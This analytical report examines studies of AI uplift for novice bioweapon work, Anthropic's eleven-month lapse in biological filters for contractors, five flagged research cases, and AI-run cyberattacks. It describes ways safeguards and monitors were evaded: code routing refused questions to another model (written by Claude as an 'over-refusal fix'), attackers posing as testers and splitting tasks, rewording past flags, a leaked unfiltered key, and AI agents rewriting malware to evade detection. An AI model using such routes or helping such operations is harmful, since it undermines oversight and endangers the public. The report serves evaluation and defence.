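Quick tests mostly measure a model's knowledge. To find out whether beginners can use that knowledge, researchers have to watch them work.

Anthropic ran several trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude 4 models much higher marks and found far fewer critical failures in them. This is evidence that the models help people plan, but the trials did not test whether participants could carry out their plans. Two larger studies published in February 2026 tested other parts of the problem.

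| | Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates | 57 beginners, some with experience of testing AI models |
| Work | five tasks in a physical laboratory | eight sets of questions and computer tasks |
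| Time | eight weeks | up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| AI models | leading models of mid-2025, safety classifiers off | several models of about the same date, safeguards on |
| Main result | 5.2% finished the core sequence with AI, 6.6% without | accuracy of just over 17% with AI, about 5% without |

(Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the second study with Christina Knight, is not the James Zhang of the attacker grid.)

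In the laboratory trial, participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked in 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that represented steps in producing a virus. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

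Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that AI made people worse at the work.

The trial is also weaker evidence against uplift than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters also expected far more people to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%.

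Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners would complete a task using the internet, the central estimate implies that 28 would do so with AI, with an interval of 15 to 52. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. The upper limit is probably the most useful result, because it indicates that very large uplift from these models is unlikely for these users and tasks.

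There were other signs of modest help. A larger share of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. On a basic cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. Anthropic co-sponsored the trial through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board, but they did not control the design.

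Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large gain, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts using the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. The assisted beginners also beat experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so the result does not mean a beginner with a chatbot can replace a virologist at work.

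AI improved scores on every test except a long virology design task, where participants scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given both groups the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that this removed much of the difficulty. If so, AI helped on the other tests partly by finding and explaining the right information. The evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants and some models refused to answer.

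### Why the results differ

Both studies recruited beginners in biology, but their skill with AI varied. Some participants in the computer study had experience in testing models or writing prompts. In the laboratory trial, everyone had four hours of AI training, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Heavier users did no better on the cell-growing task, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. An attacker who is new to biology but skilled with AI is a different threat actor from one who is new to both.

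The tasks probably matter more. Someone can copy a correct answer onto a written test without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help.

A laboratory project also requires success at several tasks, so help with an easy one may barely change how many people finish. If beginners have independent chances of 60%, 30% and 35% of completing three tasks, about 6.3% will complete all three. If AI raises only the first chance, to 75%, that share rises to 7.9%, or about six people instead of five in a group of 77. The laboratory results follow roughly this pattern, with the clearest benefit on a task that most of the internet group could already do.

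A longer trial could have found a larger gap between the groups or none at all. Eight weeks may have been too short for the AI group to turn its faster progress into completed work. But eight weeks also gave the internet group time to learn from videos and repeated failures, which may have reduced the advantage of having AI. In the computer study, a beginner facing an unfamiliar question had far less time to catch up.

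The two results are therefore compatible. Mid-2025 AI models gave beginners a lot of usable information, but their effect on finished laboratory work was small or too uncertain to measure.

Neither study shows whether beginners could make a weapon. The laboratory participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a facility or combine the tasks into one project, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing. Studies of volunteers also cannot measure how many people want this kind of help, which developers have to learn from real traffic. Results from mid-2025 do not establish what newer models can do, either. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI, whereas its own planning trials with 2025 models found a large difference. Anthropic also complains that stronger models are available by the time laboratory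 studies finish.

### Is missing expertise the bottleneck?

Some scholars of weapons programmes doubt that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), emphasise tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice and from working beside others. Written instructions leave out much of what everyone in the original laboratory knew, so a person can read every published paper on a method and still fail with it.

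Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also stresses organisation. A weapons programme needs people with different skills to work together for years, and secrecy makes it harder for them to learn from one another. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff but still failed. On this view, a chatbot that supplies better instructions removes only a lesser obstacle.

Anthropic replies that when an experiment fails, a user can describe what happened to a model and ask for help, which they can't do with a manual. The company also distinguishes skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready, from practical tips that are just missing from the official instructions. A model could plausibly pick up many of the tips from informal discussions in its training data, but recognising the right moment by eye is harder to teach through text.

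There is some evidence that models can answer questions that call for knowledge people normally get by working in the field or trying a method themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test of this knowledge. All the models tested scored above 63%, the level of a strong individual expert with a PhD, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. One of these models was open-weight, and James Zhang notes that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Its users could get this kind of help without any developer seeing them.

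A multiple-choice test makes troubleshooting easier than it is in practice, because the question identifies the problem and includes the correct answer among the options. A beginner in a laboratory may not realise that anything is wrong.

Models may also be able to extract tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using them to infer the unspoken rules behind experts' decisions and turn those rules into steps that beginners can follow. This weakens the claim that tacit knowledge can pass only from person to person. But the method needs examples of experts at work, which a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to share, and written rules can't give someone manual skill.

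Experts had expected the cell-growing task in the laboratory trial to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Anthropic had seen a similar result in a 2024 pilot with eight people, where even those without AI did surprisingly well on basic laboratory tasks. Some hands-on skills are evidently easier to learn alone than the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge argument implies. That makes beginners somewhat more worrying, but it also leaves less room for AI to help them.

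On another task, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were mistakes in explicit information, which better models could get right. The low completion rate is therefore poor evidence that the need for tacit knowledge will continue to stop novices.

The argument about organisation remains largely untested. Each participant in the laboratory trial worked alone, in a building that other people had equipped and stocked. If the hardest part of a weapons programme is building a competent team and keeping it together, the trial did not test it. AI might let one person do work that once needed several specialists, but evaluators would have to test groups over a longer period to find out.

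Evaluators could also test the dispute over tacit knowledge more directly by adding a third group with a human mentor. If the mentored beginners did far better than those with AI, mentors would be passing on something important that the models couldn't provide. If the two groups did about equally well, the historical argument would be much less reassuring.

### What beginners' failures say about experts

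A null result for beginners is very weak evidence about whether AI helps experts. A trained biologist might quickly reject a model's wrong suggestion and ask a better question, while a beginner may lack the background to notice the error. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference as one possible reason AI has helped trained researchers in other studies but did little for the beginners in theirs.

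The computer study also suggests that beginners don't use all of a model's ability. On most of the tests where a comparison was possible, the best model working alone scored higher than beginners using AI. People with better judgement might close some of that gap. But experts already know much of what a model could tell them, so they might gain less than a beginner who receives correct advice and follows it. A trial that includes only beginners can't show which effect is larger.

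A trial with experts would also need a different measure of success, because the team might finish the task with or without AI. Evaluators should track the time saved, as with professional hackers, and count failed attempts. They should also check whether AI lets the team do without a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold already contains most of the design for such a trial. Teams that include people with recent PhDs from leading programmes would work on a safe task that normally requires a world-leading specialist. One group would use the model under evaluation and the other the best models of 2023. Finding a task that is both safe and realistic would be difficult, and keeping such teams working for months would be expensive. But repeating the undergraduate trial with thousands more participants would still not answer the question about experts.

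## Biological misuse: unfiltered contractor traffic and the cases monitors found

In 2026, Anthropic published evidence on who asks for help with dangerous biology and whether its safeguards work. In August it disclosed that tens of thousands of contractors had used its models for months without the biological filters. In September it described five biological research projects that its investigators had found on its platform.

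### Eleven months without filters

AI developers pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train the models on those judgements. Anthropic gets some of this human feedback from contractors who work for outside vendors. In May 2025, it began releasing models with blocking classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. These classifiers did not run on the human-feedback platforms until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the company's August 2026 Risk Report.

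Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of just scoring a fixed set of answers. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic conceded that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker, someone with a basic technical background and the main kind of attacker the classifiers were meant to stop. It also thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

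The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have caught. The monitor therefore could not detect misuse on these platforms, and eleven months without an alert were no evidence that the contractors were harmless.

In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection it planned for future models: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of what the classifiers let through, and a search for jailbreaks. If a partner needed looser filters, Anthropic would compensate by vetting that partner carefully. On the feedback platforms, contractors got the looser filters without the careful vetting, and the flag that disabled the blocking also cut off the later review. Extra layers protect much less when a single mistake can disable several of them.

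### What the later review could find

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed on the platforms for harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potential dual use (content that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends), but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

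That conclusion is probably right. If one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon, the illustrative figure used earlier for people with technical degrees, the chance that 50,000 contractors include at least one is about 5%. But this estimate is only valid if the contractors are a random sample of the population. Someone who wanted an unfiltered model and knew that contractors had one would have had a reason to apply for the job.

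The review was least able to detect a malicious red-teamer, because red-teamers are paid to ask dangerous questions and a malicious one would have looked like a conscientious one. If one of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had an 8% chance of including it. With five malicious transcripts, the chance of including at least one would have been 34%, and the person reading the sample would still have had to recognise it as malicious.

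Anthropic was also reassured that most of the conversations were short. Its argument, as summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so short conversations are reassuring only if nobody spread a project over many of them. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi also objects that an attacker might have only one bottleneck, which a single conversation could remove. Anthropic's argument works better for beginners, who get stuck at many steps, than for a trained biologist who gets stuck at one.

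In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models contributing to known chemical or biological weapons as very low. It has now revised that February rating to low, because the assessment had not considered the human-feedback platforms. The increase is reasonable even though reviewers found no misuse, because the original rating relied on safeguards that weren't running on all the traffic. Anthropic also became less confident that it knew of every such gap, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

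In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reports that nobody took the model's parameters or accessed customer data.

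### Who is dangerous and how they reach the model

A threat model contains an actor assumption about who is dangerous and an access assumption about how that person reaches the AI system. A bank that rightly worries about invoice fraudsters and screens every online payment for them could still lose money because nobody screens payments ordered by telephone, and a more accurate description of the fraudsters wouldn't prevent that.

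The contractor gap was a failure of this second kind. Anthropic wrongly assumed that its filters would be running wherever a beginner used the model. Nothing about the contractors contradicts its other assumption, that the most worrying user was a beginner. James Zhang's grid for describing attackers would not have exposed the mistake, because none of its six attributes covers whether the attacker is a customer, a contractor or a thief.

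To find such gaps, a developer could list every route by which text reaches its models, including those used by staff, vendors and outside testers, and regularly send a harmless message that the filter is set to block through each one. One such message on the feedback platforms in May 2025 would have shown that the filter was off. A search for jailbreaks would have missed this, because jailbreaks get past a filter that is running.

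### The insiders Anthropic chose to exclude

The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard. The standard concerns the theft of a model's weights, the parameters that would let a thief run the model without filters. Anthropic also excluded all state-compromised insiders, meaning people inside the company who work for a state. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" state-compromised insiders.

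The standard still covers criminal hackers, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to ai.rud.is. It does not cover states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says no leading developer can currently stop such attacks. The controls include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the network.

Outsiders could read and criticise the decision to exclude insiders, but nobody had decided to leave the contractors unfiltered. The contractors also fell outside the security standard, though for a different reason. Anthropic had given them a model to use, so they didn't need to steal one. Anthropic had justified excluding insiders by arguing that many people using an unguarded model was a greater danger, yet for the next eleven months it gave about 50,000 people such a model.

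The exclusion may also become harder to defend as other ways of misusing a model become more difficult. Anthropic expects tighter checks on customers to make stealing the weights relatively more attractive. A developer that makes its public service harder to abuse should therefore reconsider which thieves its threat model excludes.

### Five research projects

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology section describes five cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries.

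| Case | Apparent users | Work | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | virologists using a platform that served civilian and military institutions | funding application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more harmful | blocked the original requests; later editing help got through |
| 2 | a researcher in a credible institutional setting | planning and data analysis for research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | kept the work off stronger models; weaker ones answered |
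| 3 | a reseller's customer, applying on behalf of a state-associated laboratory | funding application on how a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system | did not block it |
| 4 | a researcher in a state-supported programme | computer design of molecules based on venoms, for use as medicines | largely did not interfere |
| 5 | a researcher in a national public programme | computer redesign of toxins, mostly described as medical research | largely did not interfere |

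In the first case, the classifier worked but did not end the activity. The platform's developer hid its users' location and built a mechanism that sent questions to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of this code, because the developer presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Stronger models would have blocked the work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic considers unable to do expert-level biology. The company estimated that these two models gave mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies.

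The third user had a more capable model, Opus 5, draft an entire funding application in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifier let the work through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus.

Anthropic says the classifier behaved as designed in the last two cases. It was meant to keep beginners from learning how to make known weapons, but these were trained researchers working on new compounds. The threat model assumed too narrow a range of actors, so the classifier would have missed the work even though it was running.

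A wider filter would catch more of this work but would also obstruct medical research. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 stronger safeguards that restricted a wide range of dual-use biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the classifier to allow more benign questions while still generally blocking dual-use research.

### What Anthropic inferred about intent

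The users in these cases are working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Press accounts can make the cases sound more sinister. WDBO (2026), an American radio station, introduced the findings under the heading "Claude was asked to support making a virus more harmful". The heading fairly describes what the chikungunya research might have done to the virus, but the request was for help with a funding application, and Anthropic acknowledges that similar work could lead to better vaccines.

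None of the five cases is established misuse, since intent to harm remains unproven. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from regions where it is not available.

Anthropic's suspicions rest on evidence of uneven quality. Hiding one's location is weak evidence, because anyone in an unsupported region has to do it, whatever their purpose. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The planned use of a military research institute in the chikungunya case is stronger evidence, although such institutes also do defensive work. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. That is also suspicious, but scientists have innocent reasons to be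 secretive about unpublished work.

Anthropic argues that capable actors hide their aims behind plausible research, and that scientists may not know what their own work is for. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so a scientist's sincerity shouldn't be treated as proof that a programme is harmless. But if open malice suggests an amateur and innocent wording might suggest a professional, investigators can't clear anyone based on a conversation alone. They would need outside evidence, such as who funds the laboratory and whether it publishes its results.

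### How these users differ from the novices

Unlike the volunteers in the laboratory trial, the scientists in Anthropic's cases had training and institutional support, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. They used Claude for planning, analysis and paperwork rather than for learning basic laboratory methods.

Anthropic judged how much Claude helped these users by examining the exchanges, and did not compare the users with similar scientists who lacked Claude. Drafting a funding application in an hour could save a lot of desk work without making an experiment succeed any sooner.

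The users most resemble the moderately resourced state programmes that Anthropic named in its policy until February 2026. None of the five cases shows Claude replacing a world-leading specialist, which the current CB-2 threshold requires.

### How far five cases can be generalised

The cases show that trained scientists with links to states use Claude for potentially dangerous research, and that some go to considerable trouble to do so. Beginners are therefore not the only people who want a chatbot's help, but the cases don't show what share of the dangerous users are scientists.

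Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse. Suppose 200 beginners and 20 state scientists tried to get dangerous help, and filters stopped most beginners at their first question. Perhaps 1 in 100 beginners would then go far enough to become a published case, compared with 1 in 4 scientists. Readers would see two beginners and five scientists, although beginners outnumbered scientists ten to one.

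Which users are found also depends on which searches are run. A sweep of accounts linked to adversarial states would miss a trusted scientist in a supported country, such as the US Army researcher the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. It would also miss anyone using an open-weight model. Anthropic can cite these cases as evidence that state-linked researchers get around its controls, but it explicitly does not present them as evidence of an imminent attack.

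Anthropic proposes combining filters for the most dangerous content with trusted access, which would let only users it has verified as legitimate use its models' strongest biological abilities. It would also keep enough data to detect misuse. This suits the toxin and venom cases, where the content of a request isn't enough to show what the user wants. But it makes safety depend on vetting, which failed on the feedback platforms. A developer could test its vetting the way it tests its filters, by paying someone to apply for access with a false identity.

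## Cyberattacks: from finding flaws to running whole operations

Criminals and spies break into computer networks every day, so people who test whether AI helps with cyberattacks can build their threat models from thousands of real cases. They often organise these cases with an attack chain, a framework from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages.

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a hospital's patient records and demand money for them. The group first finds out who works at the hospital and what software it runs (reconnaissance). It then prepares its tools, such as malicious software or a fake login page (weaponisation), and gets them to the target, perhaps by email (delivery). A flaw in a program or an employee's mistake lets the group in (exploitation). The group leaves software behind so that it can return (installation) and sets up a hidden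 channel for sending instructions (command and control). Finally, it searches for the records, copies them and demands money (actions on objectives).

Evaluators can badly misjudge a model if they test only one stage of an attack. If the hospital attack takes 100 hours and the group spends 10 of them finding a flaw, a model that finds flaws instantly saves 10 hours. A model that can't find flaws but halves the work in every other stage saves 45. Evaluators who tested only flaw-finding would rate the first model as dangerous and the second as harmless.

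The ranking changes if nobody in the group can find a flaw, because the first model then makes the attack possible, while the second only speeds up an attempt that will still fail.

### What each stage costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to work out which stages of a cyberattack would take fewer resources with AI. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, drawn partly from Google's records of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models. Attackers had wanted help with tasks such as researching a target's staff, adding encryption to malware, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and picking out sensitive documents from large collections.

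The researchers used these attempts and records of past break-ins to choose seven types of attack that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. These include phishing (tricking someone into opening a file or revealing a password) and attacks on zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their selection to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. They would track how the cost of this standard set of attacks changes as AI improves.

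To find the expensive stages, the researchers studied detailed records of break-ins and recruited ten security experts from Google. The experts estimated how many days and how much money a colleague of median skill would need, without AI, to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

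| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponisation | 35.9% | 9 of 13 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 of 13 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 of 13 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 of 13 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 of 13 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 of 13 |

Weaponisation includes much of the work of building attack software, so the table doesn't show that this work is cheap. But a model that did all the weaponisation for free would still leave almost two-thirds of the cost. The averages come from only 13 attacks, so one case can distort them. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds espionage operation.

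Phishing shows how the method uses costs to decide what to test. Rodriguez and colleagues identify three hard steps: learning enough about the target, making a malicious file or link, and getting it to the person. AI could help with the first by sorting through public information, and with the second by writing a convincing message or building a convincing website. The average cost shares in the table cover several kinds of attack, so they give only a rough idea of the possible savings. If AI halved the cost of reconnaissance and weaponisation, the whole attack would cost about 28% less. Removing the entire cost of exploitation would save only about 10%.

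The evaluator then designs a test for each hard step. To test the first, the evaluator might have a model study a simulated company and work out which employee can approve payments. The evaluator would record how long this took, how often the model succeeded, how much skill the user needed, and whether the model could do the same for a hundred companies.

For their own tests, the researchers used 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. In each, a model had up to 30 commands to attack a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then experimental, solved 11. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on avoiding detection and 30% on developing malware, but only 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, and that evaluators were neglecting evasion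 and the later stages of an attack.

The model is long out of date, so its scores now matter less than the choice of tests. The challenges involved exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. None of these requires a model to deceive a person, which is central to phishing. A trial like the one described earlier for invoice fraud, with experienced clerks judging the messages, would help test this ability.

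### What past attacks leave out

The 13 attacks whose costs the experts estimated had all caused, or could have caused, exceptional damage. The sample leaves out attackers who gave up halfway. Suppose 100 groups want to attack hospitals, and 90 give up because they can't write the malware, while the other ten buy it cheaply from a criminal supplier. In the records of those ten, weaponisation would look like a minor expense, even though it stopped the other 90.

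The imaginary attacker is a median security expert at Google, which makes this problem worse. Such an expert can do things that most criminals can't, so a stage that takes the expert two days might be impossible for a beginner. Using one standard attacker made the estimates easier to compare. The researchers also asked what a more sophisticated attacker would need, but they didn't ask about a less skilled one. This is a form of mirror-imaging, because Google's experts were estimating the effort required of attackers much like themselves.

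Past attacks are still a sensible place to start, and Rodriguez and colleagues intend to update their basket. But a basket drawn from past attacks may miss something that AI makes worthwhile for the first time. Coordinating many attacks at once is particularly easy to miss because it doesn't belong to any one stage of an attack.

### An espionage campaign with little human labour

Six months after the Google DeepMind framework appeared, Anthropic detected a campaign whose main novelty was its coordination. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful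 of break-ins.

The human operators chose the targets. Their software then divided the work among several copies of Claude, which mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. The operators approved the start of an attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of which data to take.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At ten minutes of review per four-hour task, one person could in principle supervise 24 such tasks at once. An evaluator worried about this kind of attacker should count how many intrusions one operator can run, allowing for the time needed to check results, because Claude sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work.

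Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but didn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. Speed is good evidence of automation, but hackers were automating their scans long before language models existed. To measure uplift, Anthropic would have needed to compare this well-resourced group with a similar one that used only conventional tools. The company warned that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale, although these attackers were professionals who had built their own software to direct Claude.

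Outsiders had little to check because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have searched for. It has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes such traces for several cases. Anthropic also notes that its identification of one Russian group is consistent with public reporting.

Security companies disagree about how far this kind of automation has gone. The Russian company BI.ZONE concluded in June 2026, in its study of criminal forums, *Dark AI*, that attackers could not yet fully automate an attack. Check Point describes a ransomware case in which AI ran the whole operation after a person had started it, according to a Finnish news report, ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*. The companies may partly disagree about what counts as full automation. People decided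 to attack in both Check Point's case and Anthropic's, and GTG-1002's operators also made later decisions.

The espionage group got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Another hacker also claimed to be an authorised tester and met little resistance. According to Lawfare, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got around those by rewording the requests. A monitor that judges each request separately will have trouble telling such users from real security testers, who ask for much the same things.

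### What 832 banned accounts show

Investigators often compare attackers using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques that is more detailed than the attack chain. One of the goals it lists is lateral movement, or getting from the first compromised machine to others on the network.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used the catalogue to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. Some 84% had used it to evade defences, which supports Google DeepMind's complaint that evaluators were paying too little attention to evasion.

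These figures describe what people asked Claude to do and may not cover everything they did. Someone could, for example, ask Claude to write malware and then use other tools to move through a network. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, so it isn't surprising that writing software was the most common request.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the actor, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and it could explain all of it. If the true mix of accounts had stayed the same, but investigators had become about two and a half times as likely to catch and document riskier accounts, relative to less risky ones, the published share would have risen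 by the same amount.

Searches for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. These changes are some evidence of a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out, but they are fairly small, and better detection could also have produced them.

The sample also can't support Guru and colleagues' claim that more attackers are using AI. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail to classify them. People who kept a project going for weeks probably left more detail than those who asked a few questions and gave up.

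The group GTG-1002 received the study's maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. A monitor that ranked accounts by their number of techniques would therefore not have singled it out. ATT&CK has entries for the individual techniques but none for an AI system that chooses and connects them. Anthropic is developing ways to detect that behaviour directly and is discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE.

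Lateral movement was the best single sign of a risky account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, which gives heavy weight to such activity.

### Whether finding flaws is the smaller danger

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain" (the attack chain) than in the development of exploits alone. Its strongest example is a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine. The group used AI in every part of its operations, from listing targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software could no longer detect it. This removed much of the time that defenders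 normally gain by learning to recognise an attacker's tools.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for theft and extortion, began most of their break-ins with stolen passwords or keys, so they didn't need to find a new flaw. In one case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A test of how well AI finds flaws would have missed most of what made these criminals dangerous.

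But in one case from the same report, finding flaws was a large part of the operation. A Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for flaws around the clock, and one of its automated projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two members were computing undergraduates, much like the attacker in Magic's safety policy.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and did not estimate how much harm came from help with each stage. Nearly all the misuse involved its less capable models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the Mythos class, which has additional safeguards. Guru and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws, so the monitors saw what attackers could do with models that were weaker at this task. Anthropic's claim is a good reason to test more than exploit development,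 but it could become less true once attackers can use stronger models.

### Testing complete attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on separate skills and on complete simulated attacks. In the single-skill tests, a model does things like analyse an unfamiliar program or break into a website. The simulated attacks take place on practice networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, across about 20 machines. Another, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

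A model can do well on tests of separate skills and still often fail to complete a full attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks but completed "The Last Ones" in only 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

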